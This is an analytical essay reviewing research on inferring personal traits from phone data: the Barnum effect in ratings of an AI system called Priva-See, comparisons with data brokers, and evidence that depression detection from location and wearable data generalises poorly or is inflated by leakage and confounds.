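People readily accept descriptions of themselves that contain little information, a tendency psychologists now call the Barnum effect. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, a typed sketch with each student's name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of the 13 statements came from an astrology book. On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true (78%). That is higher than the 65.5% of statements that Priva-See's participants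 rated at least somewhat accurate, even though Forer's sketch contained no information about any particular student. Forer compared such statements to saying that a person has two eyes, which is true but doesn't distinguish that person from anyone else.

People also judge software to be accurate when it has no information about them. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology or a personality test. Participants rated the validity of favourable predictions attributed to AI at about 5.1 out of 7, and that of astrological ones about 0.7 points lower. In a pilot reported in *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about recent emotional events while a meter appeared to measure the mood of their writing. The meter moved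 at random, yet participants' median rating of it was "slightly accurate". One participant excused its mistakes by saying, "I did not give it enough to work with".

The same effect was possible for many of Priva-See's statements, since 23.9% concerned "you or someone close to you". Suppose one person in 20 has some illness and a participant counts ten people as close. If cases occur independently, the chance that at least one of the eleven has the illness is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, so a model that named an illness this common at random would be right that often.

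People may also rate a statement as more accurate if they welcome it. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the statements they rated accurate and 27% of those they rated extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues discuss this as an effect of accuracy on comfort, but part of the association could run in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues found that unfavourable predictions scored 1.2 points lower for validity than favourable ones, although all of them were fictitious.

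Still, the participants rated nearly a third of the statements inaccurate, including some flattering ones. One participant liked the idea of seeming rich but marked the income estimate as wrong. Participants also judged each statement separately, which Forer considered less misleading than judging a whole description. A correct insurance policy number cannot be a lucky guess, but names, exact addresses and identifying numbers appeared in only about 5% of statements.

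Radway and colleagues ran no control to show how much of the 48.8% depends on the phone's contents. Researchers could test this by mixing in statements generated from another participant's phone and counting how many the participants rate as accurate. If they rated 10% of the borrowed statements as accurate, the phone data would explain most of the result, but at 40% it would explain little.

### The comparison with data brokers

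The Priva-See paper compares Priva-See with data brokers, companies that compile and sell profiles of consumers, and cites an average accuracy of 24.4% for brokers' guesses about gender and age. The figure comes from *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), which checked how often web users whom brokers had labelled as men aged 25 to 54 belonged to that group. Choosing users at random would have been right 26.5% of the time, so the labels were useless for this purpose. But the brokers were tested on one fixed question, whereas Priva-See could choose a different topic for each person, depending on what the phone contained.

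Neumann and colleagues also tested broader labels. Of the users whom brokers had labelled as interested in sports, 87.4% were, compared with 67% of the population. For travel, the figures were 72.8% and 56%. These numbers would make the brokers look much better than Priva-See, partly because more than half the population has each interest anyway.

Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) provide a closer comparison in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*. They asked 183 American Facebook users, also from Prolific, to rate the labels that advertisers could use to target them. Some labels came from data brokers and others from Facebook itself.

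| Source of the statements | Rated fully accurate | Given the lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Priva-See | 48.8% | 17.8% |
| Facebook's own data | 51.7% | 25.3% |
| Data brokers | 40.6% | 40.5% |

Priva-See's participants had five rating options, while the Facebook users had four. Priva-See also had the advantage of being rated on its model's five best statements, whereas the Facebook users rated a random sample of their labels. Its statements were still fully right slightly less often than Facebook's labels, though more often than the brokers'. But they were often far more intimate than an advertising label, and producing them took only a few minutes with one phone.

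The older systems made similar mistakes. The Facebook users rated 47.2% of the brokers' labels for income and wealth "not at all accurate", and thought that about a quarter of the imperfect broker labels had probably been right in the past. Neumann and colleagues found that brokers identified men correctly 37.2% of the time in households with children and 51.4% in those without. They attribute the difference partly to families sharing devices.

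### Are the figures a lower bound?

Radway and colleagues argue that their accuracy figures are a lower bound on what industry could achieve. They used open models with no special training, eight graphics processors, about three minutes of computing per participant, ten photos and a single location. A large technology company could train a model for the task, give it every photo on the phone and let it run as long as necessary.

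Better methods can extract more from the same data. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected ten photos from each of 251 people and tried to infer 12 attributes, including income level, occupation and health. Their system examined the photos one at a time and in groups of three, and a language model then asked follow-up questions about anything still unclear. The system improved average accuracy by 10.8% over the best existing methods and beat human analysts by 15.0% on abstract attributes such as personality type. The volunteers supplied the correct answers, so the system could not score well by making vague statements that people would accept. But they also picked photos that subtly reflected those attributes, which made the task easier than working from an ordinary camera roll.

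The argument is convincing about how much a company could find out, but weaker about the 48.8%, part of which may come from participants agreeing with vague statements. Accuracy also depends on how many statements a system makes. A company that made only its five best guesses per person would probably be more accurate than Priva-See, but one that wanted a complete profile of every user would have to include less certain guesses and could be less accurate.

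### Reading a fact and predicting a state

Priva-See found the Concerta prescription and the insurance policy by reading existing records. The model had to interpret each record and work out whom it concerned and whether it was still current. Guessing income from an address is different because the income isn't recorded on the phone, so the model has to rely on what is usually true of people who live there.

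Priva-See used both methods to infer that participants belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. For one participant, it relied on a term in their contacts that the church commonly uses. For another, it relied on the large number of members living nearby. The second participant rated the inference accurate, but the same reasoning would have identified every neighbour as a member, whatever their religion.

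The results by data source fit this distinction fairly well. Statements based on calendars, contacts and screenshots, which contain written facts, were more accurate than average. Statements based on area codes were the most accurate, perhaps because it is easy to infer from them where someone lives or used to live. The most common errors were assumptions about income.

Stronger models should make fewer reading errors, especially if they can check a date or a name against more of the record. But if two people have the same records on their phones and only one of them is depressed, no model can tell from the records which one it is. A calendar full of therapy sessions shows that its owner is in treatment, but not whether this week is worse than last week. Some predictions only require reading the user's plans. For example, a model that can see a dentist's appointment for Tuesday can predict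 where the user will be that day.

Priva-See also took only one snapshot of each phone. A calendar may go back years, but the app did not record behaviour over time, and the researchers did not test whether the system could detect changes in a person's life. In 3.4% of the errors, the model mistook the participant's current location for their home; one of these participants was in a doctor's office. A few nights of GPS data would have corrected these errors. A system that builds its user model from constant screenshots would find many more written facts than Priva-See did, but it would still have to predict a low mood that its user never mentioned to anyone.

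## Depression detected across people from location and phone use

Depression often makes people less active, disturbs their sleep and keeps them at home, and a phone can record signs of all three. Researchers have tried to identify depressed people from location and phone use alone. An app that could do this might find people who have never told a doctor about their symptoms. Because this is between-person prediction, a model should be tested on people whose data were not used to train it. In most of this research, "depressed" means scoring above a cut-off on a questionnaire, which is not a diagnosis.

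### Large correlations in small samples

StudentLife, published in 2014, supplied one of the field's few public datasets. *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction* (Adler, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which reused the data, reports that the participants were 48 students taking a programming class at Dartmouth College in spring 2013. Only ten were women. For ten weeks, an app on their Android phones logged movement, location, nearby Bluetooth devices and phone locking. It also detected when conversations took place, without recording what people said. *Improving Depression Severity Prediction from Passive Sensing* reports that depression severity correlated with sleep duration, the number and length of conversations, and the number of Bluetooth encounters, a rough measure of how many people were nearby.

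In their 2015 GPS study, Saeb and colleagues found that PHQ-9 depression scores had a correlation of −0.63 with circadian movement, which measures how closely a person's location follows a 24-hour rhythm, and −0.58 with normalised entropy. People with regular days, and people who divided their time more evenly between places, tended to have fewer symptoms. Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016) tried to replicate the result in *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, using ten weeks of data from 48 students. They found correlations of −0.43 to −0.46 for circadian movement, entropy and location variance, which measures how widely a person's coordinates are spread. Predictions based on a correlation of that size would place about 65 people in 100 on the correct side of the median PHQ-9 score.

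The replication was encouraging, but both samples were small. Only 18 participants in the 2015 study had enough GPS data, so the 95% interval around −0.63 runs from about −0.23 to −0.85. Small samples also tend to produce overestimates. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed 0.47 in size with 18 people, and 0.28 with 48. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 18 people would therefore have to estimate it at more than twice its true size to report a significant result.

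### Where 89% accuracy comes from

Reviews of wearable devices made detection look even more promising. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of performance of wearable artificial intelligence* (Abd-Alrazaq, AlSaad and colleagues, 2023) examined 54 studies and reported a pooled accuracy of 0.89. That figure is the average of the highest accuracy in each study, but later papers, including *Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* (Terhorst, Messner and colleagues, 2025), cite it as the average accuracy of such models.

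Researchers often test several algorithms on the same participants, and the best one's lead is usually partly due to chance. Suppose a team tests ten models on 50 people, and each model would be right 70% of the time in the long run. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 80% on average. Real models make many of the same errors, so the effect is smaller, but it still inflates the reported accuracy on average.

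In a newer review, *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled 16 studies and found an AUC of 0.96. By their count, 11 of the 16 used one public dataset, Depresjon. Nine list what appear to be the same 55 people, 23 of them depressed, who had worn activity monitors on their wrists, so these findings are not independent, like those from the repeated analyses of the myPersonality volunteers. The pooled figures also came only from internal validation, in which researchers test a model on data from the same source they used to build it.

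### From 57 students to 5,262 app users

In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether results from student samples held in a much larger and more varied group. They used the same app, features and models for both groups, so a difference in method cannot explain a difference in results.

The app was MindDoc, a mood tracker that asks users short sets of questions up to three times a day. Over two weeks, 17 of the questions cover symptoms of depression. The researchers followed the World Health Organization's criteria for mild depression, counting people as depressed if they had at least two of three core symptoms (low mood, loss of interest and fatigue) and at least two other symptoms, such as disturbed sleep or poor concentration.

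For the first sample, the researchers recruited 112 students at a university in the north-eastern United States. They excluded those who had not completed the survey or had fewer than 1,000 GPS records, which left 57. The second sample began with 15,095 MindDoc users who had volunteered through the app. Excluding people outside the United States and those with too little data left 5,262 people from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., with 56.7 million GPS records.

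The researchers computed 170 features from two weeks of GPS data per person, including distance travelled, time at home, the number of places visited and the regularity of daily routines. They trained three kinds of model 100 times each, holding out a random fifth of the people for testing each time. Logistic regression did best in both samples, although the other two methods can capture more complicated patterns. The table shows its average AUCs.

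| Data given to the model | 57 students | 5,262 app users |
|---|---|---|
| GPS features | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographics, such as age and gender | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.60 |

In the larger sample, a few answers from the sign-up form predicted depression slightly better than two weeks of location tracking. Adding the GPS and step data to those answers raised the AUC by only 0.01.

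The drop in AUC from 0.82 to 0.57 would make a screening programme nearly useless. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 are depressed and a clinic wants to identify 80 of them. If the model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in people with and without depression, a model with an AUC of 0.82 would also flag about 290 people who are not depressed, so 21% of those flagged would be depressed. A model with an AUC of 0.57 would flag about 650 people who are not depressed, and only 11% of those flagged would be depressed, compared with 10% if the clinic chose people at random.

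One possible explanation is that the same behaviour means different things in different groups. A day's travel that is ordinary for a 22-year-old in a city may be exceptional for a 78-year-old in the countryside. Müller and colleagues therefore divided the large sample into nearly 200 subgroups of at least 50 people, by gender, age, education, urban or rural home, sexual orientation and ethnicity, and by pairs of these. They trained a separate model for each subgroup. The AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and averaged 0.52, lower than the single model's 0.57, probably because each model was trained on fewer people. Even the 0.65 is weak evidence that depression was easier to detect in that subgroup, because the AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the highest of 200 values with that spread would be about 0.65 by chance.

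The researchers also grouped people by how they moved, after statistically removing the part of their movement related to depression. Splitting the sample into two to five clusters did not help, and finer splits made the predictions worse. Keeping only people with many GPS records did not reliably improve the results either. The weak result therefore does not seem to come from sparse data or from a few groups that the model failed to learn.

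Müller and colleagues suggest that students at one university not only are similar in age and education but also follow the same timetable and rules, so a student who stays in all week stands out. Among adults in general, a person may be at home because of small children, remote work, flu or severe depression, and these causes can't be distinguished by GPS alone. This would explain why analysing subgroups did not restore the lost accuracy, since people of the same age and gender across the country don't share a timetable.

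The students' 0.82 may also be too high. Its reported margin of 0.03 comes from repeated splits of the same 57 people. A standard formula gives a range of about 0.71 to 0.93 for a new group of 57 students, assuming half are depressed. The students also took part in the spring semester of 2020, when the pandemic closed American campuses, whereas data collection from the app users ended that February.

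The app users were also unrepresentative of the country. All of them had chosen to install a mood tracker, 69% were women and 61% were aged 18 to 25. Many who scored below the cut-off for depression may still have had some symptoms, which would make the two groups harder to tell apart than depressed and healthy people in the general population. The study therefore gives a good estimate of how the method would work for users of such an app, but a less certain one for other people.

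### Nine detectors at two universities

Müller and colleagues trained separate models for their two samples. They did not test whether a model built in one place works in another, which a company would need to know before selling it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *GLOBEM*, using data from two American universities. Each university had followed students for ten weeks in spring 2018 and again in spring 2019. The four datasets covered 534 students and included features for location, phone use, physical activity and sleep. Depending on the dataset, 36% to 50% had at least mild symptoms by the weekly questionnaire.

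The researchers rebuilt nine published depression detectors, including the one from Saeb's 2015 study. They first trained each detector on some students in a dataset and tested it on other students in the same dataset. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of depressed people and the percentage of non-depressed people that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

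On average, the detectors scored 18.9 points below their published results. Saeb and colleagues' 2015 method fell from 79.1% to 52.2% for symptoms at the end of term. Some of the other detectors had lost useful features because the two universities had not both collected Bluetooth, call or Wi-Fi data. This accounted for about seven points of the drop for two earlier methods from the GLOBEM team. But Saeb and colleagues' method still had all its original features, so missing data cannot explain its fall. Most of the original code was unavailable, and small differences in the rebuilt versions may have lowered the scores. Xu and colleagues suspect that researchers had tuned some features to the particular group they were studying.

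Three newer methods did better, with average scores of 72% to 75% for end-of-term symptoms. None of the nine methods reached 60% for symptoms in a given week.

In the stricter test, the team trained models on three datasets and used them to predict weekly symptoms in the fourth. The best existing detector had an AUC of 54.1%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The team also tried eight methods for domain generalisation, which means making a model work on data from a new source. One of them trains two networks against each other. The first learns to detect depression, while the second learns to predict which dataset a student came from, using the first network's internal features. The first network is also trained to make that prediction as hard as possible, which is meant to leave features that work on any dataset. Engineers had developed most of the eight methods for images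 and text, and none exceeded an AUC of 52.3% on the students' data.

### The reordering puzzle

Xu and colleagues then designed a method of their own, called Reorder. It starts with a table of a student's features over 28 days. Software cuts the table into ten pieces of about three days each and shuffles them. A neural network has to estimate from the original table whether the student is depressed, and also work out from the shuffled table which of 200 preset orders the software used. The two tasks share the network's first layers, and training reduces the sum of their errors:

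total error = depression error + α × reordering error

Here α sets the puzzle's weight. To solve the puzzle, the shared layers must learn how one stretch of days usually leads into the next. People's routines differ, but nearly everyone's have some continuity from day to day, so the researchers expected features based on continuity to transfer better than features based on the habits of one group of students. The network solves the puzzle only during training, and it receives a new student's days in their true order.

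Reorder reached an average AUC of 57.5% on unseen datasets, compared with 51.6% for the same kind of network without the puzzle. The gain is statistically reliable but small, and Reorder still did no better than Müller's GPS model. Its AUC on its own training data was 74.9%, so most of what it had learned about those students did not apply to others. The researchers consider the method far from ready for practical use.

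### Differences between people and the passage of time

The four datasets also allowed the team to ask what makes transfer so difficult. A model may fail because the university is different, because the students are different or because a year has passed. The best AUCs for weekly symptoms were:

| Training and test data | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| One university, then the other | 53.1% |
| One year, then the other, with mostly different students | 54.2% |
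| One year, then the other, with the same students | 61.6% |

The models did much better when tested on the same students, even a year later. Xu and colleagues conclude that differences between individuals cause more of the difficulty than change over time does.

The comparison supports them, but the last figure comes from only 81 returning students and has another possible explanation. A student with symptoms in one spring is more likely than others to have them in the next. A model that recognised returning students by their habits could therefore repeat the previous year's answers without detecting anything about their present mood. In a separate test, a simple model given ten samples per student correctly identified the student out of 534 in 87.4% of cases, so people's habits are distinctive.

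Because people are easy to recognise from their data, there is also reason to distrust scores from random splits. One of the wearables studies that Liu and colleagues pooled drew 4,125 samples from the 55 people in the Depresjon dataset, so a random split of those samples would put the same people in both the training and the test data.

Some links between behaviour and depressive symptoms held in all four GLOBEM datasets. Students with symptoms tended to sleep less, unlock their phones more often, stay at home more and be less active. These tendencies agree with what clinicians know about depression, but they are too weak to identify which students have symptoms, because students differ so much in sleep and activity for other reasons.

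Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to the pandemic years in a companion paper, *GLOBEM Dataset*. They tested 18 methods on data from 497 students at one university from 2018 to 2021 and found that the methods "can barely generalize across datasets". Daily step counts fell by nearly half in 2020 and 2021, so activity that was unusually low in 2018 was ordinary in 2020.

### Training on more than one study

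Combining studies might help if models fail because each was trained on only one kind of person. Adler and colleagues combined StudentLife with CrossCheck, a study of 61 people in treatment for schizophrenia or related disorders. The two studies used different questions about depression, so the researchers predicted sleep quality and stress instead. For each participant with at least 30 answers, they trained one model on other people from the same study and another on people from both studies.

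They repeated this with 432 combinations of model settings and counted how often each approach did significantly better than always guessing the average answer in the training data.

| What the model predicted | Trained on one study | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep quality, CrossCheck | 24 of 432 | 67 of 432 |
| Sleep quality, StudentLife | 19 of 432 | 35 of 432 |
| Stress, CrossCheck | 28 of 432 | 86 of 432 |
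| Stress, StudentLife | 9 of 432 | 16 of 432 |

The combined data helped in every row. But at the 5% significance level, about 22 of 432 useless models would pass by chance, and the models trained on one study passed no more often than that. Even with both studies, at least 80% of the settings failed to beat the guess. The lowest errors were similar for the two approaches, so more data made success depend less on finding the right settings but did not improve the best result.

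The finding is encouraging, since data from people with schizophrenia could easily have made predictions for students worse. It is consistent with GLOBEM, because every model in this comparison had trained on other people from the test person's own study, whereas GLOBEM's strictest test kept the whole test dataset out of training.

Adler and colleagues also tried training on only the data most similar to each test person's behaviour, but in most cases this increased the error. Müller's clusters had failed in much the same way. Matching people on behaviour does not ensure that the behaviour reflects the same mood, since two people with the same sleep and travel patterns may feel quite different.

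### When the recruitment site predicts the answer

Hehlmann, Tutunji and colleagues report a stronger result in *Using Wearable Data to Detect Depression in a Cross-Population Study*. They combined two weeks of smartwatch data from 187 students in the Netherlands and 95 patients at an outpatient clinic in Germany. All wore the same Garmin watch model, which recorded heart rate, steps and sleep. A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more counted as depression. On people held out from training, the predictive model had an AUC of 0.82, the same as Müller's student model but in a larger and more varied sample.

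By the PHQ-9 cut-off, 82 of the 95 outpatients were depressed, compared with 47 of the 187 students. The Dutch study had excluded students with scores of 14 or more, which widened the gap. Anyone who knew only where a person had joined the study could therefore make a good guess at whether that person was depressed. Hehlmann and colleagues found an AUC of 0.78 for the site alone, and 0.85 for the site and watch data together.

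The watch model did not receive the site as a feature, but it could have learned to recognise the site from the other data. The outpatients were older on average, lived in another country and were less likely to be students, all of which can affect sleep and activity. GLOBEM shows that a model can learn such a distinction easily. With data from only 50 students, a small model could tell which of the four datasets a new student belonged to in 96.8% of cases.

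A model that predicted depression only from whether someone was an outpatient or a student would have an AUC of about 0.78, without detecting any signs of depression. Pairing each of the 129 depressed people with each of the 153 others gives 19,737 pairs. In 58% of them, the depressed person is an outpatient and the other person is a student, so the model would rank them correctly. In another 39%, both people come from the same site, so the model would give them equal scores, which count as half correct. In the remaining 3%, the depressed person is a student and the other person is an outpatient, so the model would rank them incorrectly. The AUC would therefore be 0.58 + 0.39/2.

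A model that recognised the site perfectly would need an AUC of only about 0.62 within each site to reach 0.82 overall. The watch model may have recognised the site less than perfectly, in which case its AUC within each site must have been higher. Adding the watch data to the site raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.85, which also suggests that the watch data added information. But the test set was small, and the 95% interval for the watch model's 0.82 (0.75 to 0.96) includes the 0.78 for the site alone.

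Separate AUCs for students and outpatients would show how well the model detects depression among similar people. A stricter check would be to train the model on data from one site and test it on data from the other, but Hehlmann and colleagues could not do this because depression was so unevenly distributed between the two. The same problem can arise in any study that recruits patients at a clinic and healthy participants elsewhere.

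### Phone use compared with location

Location may be a poor choice of data for detecting depression. *Multimodal Digital Phenotyping Study in Patients With Major Depressive Episodes* found that none of five location features, including time at home and distance travelled, significantly predicted PHQ-9 scores in a sample of patients and healthy people, but longer incoming calls were associated with lower scores.

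In a 2025 study of 107 adults, most of them young women, Terhorst and colleagues found that longer screen time went with more severe depression (r = 0.37), a stronger correlation than most location features have. Together, the sensor features in their best model explained about 20% of the variance in scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about self-harm. People's own daily ratings of mood, stress, sleep and similar matters explained 35%, and the ratings and sensor features together explained 45%.

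The sensors therefore seem to add to what people report about themselves. However, the researchers selected the best features and measured the variance explained on the same 107 people. They adjusted for the number of features but did not test the models on new people, so these figures describe how well the models fit this sample. The interval around the 20% of variance explained by the sensors runs from 8% to 36%.

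### What the pooled studies find

Meta-analyses give a better idea of how strong these associations are. Terhorst and colleagues pooled results on GPS features from 19 studies with 2,930 participants. The right-hand column below gives the prediction interval, the range expected to contain the true correlation in a new study 95% of the time.

| Feature | Pooled correlation with depression | Prediction interval |
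|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.20 |
| Normalised entropy | −0.17 | −0.44 to 0.13 |
| Location variance | −0.17 | −0.36 to 0.04 |
| Time at home | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.27 |
| Circadian movement | −0.36 | −0.91 to 0.64 |

Circadian movement was the strongest feature in the 2015 study, but its link to depression varied so much across five studies that the average is not significantly different from zero. Distance had the most consistent link, though more than half the people in that analysis came from a single dataset of 1,046. With a correlation of 0.25, one would pick the more depressed of two random people about 58% of the time, close to the 57% that Müller and colleagues found with 170 features.

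Even these averages may be too high. None of the 19 studies registered its analysis in advance, and only four were large enough to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably. For most features, smaller studies reported stronger correlations than larger ones, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. The exception was distance, for which smaller studies tended to report weaker correlations.

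Results for young people are weaker still. *Passive Smartphone Sensing of Adolescents' Mental Health* combined 45 samples with 2,939 participants aged 12 to 24 and found an overall correlation of 0.12 between phone data and mental health, so phone data explained about 1.4% of the variance. The associations were stronger in non-student samples than in student samples. If a shared campus routine made symptoms easier to detect, one would expect the reverse, although the analysis also covered mental health outcomes other than depression.

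*The Role of Digital Biomarkers in Physiological Signal-Based Depression Assessment* (Lee, Kang and Lee, 2026) is the broadest recent review, covering 132 studies and 57,852 participants. It pools results from only 22 of the studies, because the others differed too much in what they measured or reported. Depressed people took 4.75 minutes longer to fall asleep and spent 32 minutes longer in bed than people without depression, but their total sleep time was not significantly different. A phone or watch that records time lying in bed as sleep could therefore miss one of the clearer signs of depression.

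Depressed people were also less active, by 0.71 standard deviations on average. If activity is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, that difference corresponds to an AUC of 0.69. But the prediction interval runs from 2.18 standard deviations less activity to 0.71 more, so a new study might find that activity separates the groups very well, with an AUC of 0.94, or that depressed people are more active. The average comes from five studies with 462 participants, too few to establish why results vary so much between studies.

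Lee and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough and that personalised systems combining several kinds of data are superior. Their pooled results support the first claim but do not test the second, because each meta-analysis covered only one measure. In the large tests on new people, combining data helped little. Müller's model reached 0.60 with GPS, steps and demographics, and Reorder reached 0.575 with location, phone use, activity and sleep. Personalised models may do better, but they need earlier mood reports from the person they assess, which a screening app would not have for a new user.

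## Depression tracked within one person over months

Patients in treatment can report their mood daily or weekly, which may give researchers enough data to train a separate model for each person and test it on that person's later months.

The case for personal models is that the same behaviour can mean different things in different people. In *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024) found that one participant's location entropy was higher when their depression was worse (r = 0.40), while another's was lower (r = −0.59). A model that gives entropy the same weight for everyone must be wrong about at least one of them. Across all participants, the strongest correlation between a behavioural feature and depression was only 0.07, for wake-up time.

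Lampe, Collins and Lee (2026), in *Interindividual differences in digital phenotypes of major depressive disorder*, found two to three behavioural profiles among 297 people with depression. One large group had moderate, fairly steady values on every measure, while others slept less, had lower heart rate variability and had less social contact. The review *Beyond Detection* cites several studies in which personalised models did better than models trained on a whole sample. GLOBEM's finding that differences between individuals harmed prediction more than the passage of a year also favours personalised models. Their main drawback is that each can learn from only one person's data.

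### Forecasts for 183 students

Balliu and colleagues studied students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had symptoms of depression or anxiety and were receiving online support or clinical care. For up to 40 weeks, the students' phones recorded location, screen use and calls. The students also took a computerised depression test, scored from 0 to 100, in which each question depends on earlier answers. The 183 students in the analysis took the test a median of 13 times, about ten days apart.

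The researchers computed 1,325 features for each day. To get a label for each day, they interpolated between each person's test scores with a smooth curve. They then fitted an elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets many of them to zero. They trained it on the first 70% of each person's record and tested it on the last 30%. For the median participant, that means about nine real scores for training and four for testing, since the interpolated labels added no new information about mood.

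They compared three kinds of model. The ranges in the table reflect different ways of interpolating the scores.

| Model | What can differ between people | Variance explained in the test period |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | Nothing | Under 5% |
| One model with a personal constant | The average score | 30–46% |
| A separate model for each person | The average score and the weight of every feature | 37–66% |

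The separate models did best with a very smooth curve (66%) and worst when each score was carried forward until the next test (37%). With the smooth curve, they explained 84% of the variance one week after the training period and 73% after four weeks. The paper's abstract reports at least 80% "up to three weeks in advance". Those three weeks are counted from the end of the training period. The phones kept recording during that time, and the models estimated each day's mood from data up to that day. The result therefore shows how long a model can be used without new test scores, not that today's phone data can predict how someone will feel in three weeks.

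Balliu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the personal models' advantage came from knowing each person's average. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review that discusses their study, warns that such a model can predict well without learning how anyone's distress responds to changes in behaviour.

### How test answers leak into training

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers that a model would not have in real use reaches it during training. The table gives weekly depression scores for two invented people.

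| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two models have learned nothing about depression. The first identifies whose phone the data came from and predicts that person's average score in the training data. The second identifies the training weeks closest in time and predicts the average of the scores just before and after, or the last known score if there is no later one. Their average errors depend on which weeks the researcher holds out for testing.

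| Data held out for testing | Error when recognising the person | Error when recognising neighbouring weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 2 and 5, picked at random | 1.75 | 0 |
| Weeks 5 and 6, the latest | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| All six weeks of one person | 10.5 (using the other person's average) | No neighbouring weeks to use |

The second model predicts the random weeks perfectly because each falls between two weeks whose scores it already has. This is leakage, since a real forecast for week 5 couldn't use the score from week 6. Recognising the person is not leakage in a later-time test, because a real app would have its owner's history. But a model can recognise the person without detecting any change in mood from the sensors, so it also has to beat the person-mean baseline.

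Real models can easily exploit both stable differences between people and similarities between neighbouring days. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), which followed students with wearable devices, stable differences between people accounted for 53% to 91% of the variance in the outcomes. Neighbouring days are easy to match when features are averages over the past two weeks or month, because these averages barely change from one day to the next. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, citing earlier work, reports that a test unsuited to the intended use can inflate performance by 100% to 300%.

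*Predicting and Understanding College Student Mental Health with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Roy Chowdhury, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from the College Experience Study, which followed 217 Dartmouth College students between 2017 and 2022. A weekly four-question survey of anxiety and depression placed each student in one of four categories, from normal to severe. The researchers' personal models identified the category correctly 91% of the time, but the researchers had randomly assigned 80% of the data to training and 20% to testing. The survey asks about the previous two weeks, so consecutive answers partly describe the same days.

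Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning*, tried the same type of neural network on data from the same study, training on each student's earliest 70% of records and testing on the last 20%. Its accuracy was 67%, compared with 55% for always predicting "normal". This result is not fully comparable with the 91%, because Feng and colleagues trained one network for all students and made the task harder by withholding the last week of sensor data before each survey. The random split also can't explain why Roy Chowdhury's simpler personal models reached only 70% under the same split. Still, 91% accuracy on a random split is not evidence that the method can forecast depression in a student's later months.

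Balliu and colleagues avoided the error in the invented example by splitting each record by time and, to prevent leakage, drawing the training curve through the training scores alone. However, they took the correct answers for the test period from a curve drawn through the whole record, so the training scores pulled the answers just after the training period towards the data used to train the model. This did not give the model any test answers, but it may have made the first weeks of the test period easier to predict. Smoothing also removed short-term changes that a clinician might want to know about.

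Balliu and colleagues also used a lenient measure of accuracy. Their R² is the squared correlation between predictions and scores, which doesn't penalize predictions for being too high or too low overall. If a patient's scores fall from 60 to 58 to 56 and the model predicts 40, 39 and 38, the squared correlation is a perfect 1.0, although every prediction is at least 18 points too low. The headline figures also pool everyone's data, so a model can score higher by telling people apart. Within individuals, the median R² was 47%, counting only the 113 of 143 people whose mood the personal models predicted significantly.

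The abstract also reports that phone features reduced prediction error by 65.7% compared with a baseline model that used only a personal constant and the day of the study. But the baseline's median error was about 40% of the true score, roughly twice the 20–23% of the single model for everyone, and even that single model explained almost none of the variance. The baseline probably performed badly because it extended each person's early trend too far into the future. Beating it by a wide margin is therefore weak evidence that sensor data improve prediction, and adding the phone features raised R² by only 7.1%.

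### Eleven patients tested on later months

Schreynemackers and colleagues used a stricter test in a German study called MONDY. For up to a year, 15 adults with recurrent major depression wore a smartwatch and used a phone app. Every evening, they rated their low mood and loss of interest, each from 0 to 10, for a daily total out of 20, so the researchers did not need to interpolate. The app also asked for short voice recordings, so its data were not purely passive.

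Eleven patients supplied enough data. For each one, the researchers trained a linear model (an elastic net) and a nonlinear one (a random forest, which averages many decision trees) and tested them on the following month. They repeated this from different starting points in the patient's record. To scale the features and fill gaps, they used only data from the training days.

The baseline was each patient's average from the training period. The table shows how many points closer the models came than this baseline, on average. A negative number means the model did worse, and an asterisk marks a statistically reliable reduction in error.

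| Patient | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1.23* | 1.07* |
| F | 0.76* | 0.75* |
| K | 0.22* | 0.39* |
| A | 0.15* | 0.19* |
| C | 0.10* | 0.09 |
| J | 0.08* | 0.21* |
| O | 0.07* | 0.25* |
| G | 0.05* | 0.12* |
| M | 0.04 | 0.24* |
| H | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| N | −0.09 | −0.33 |

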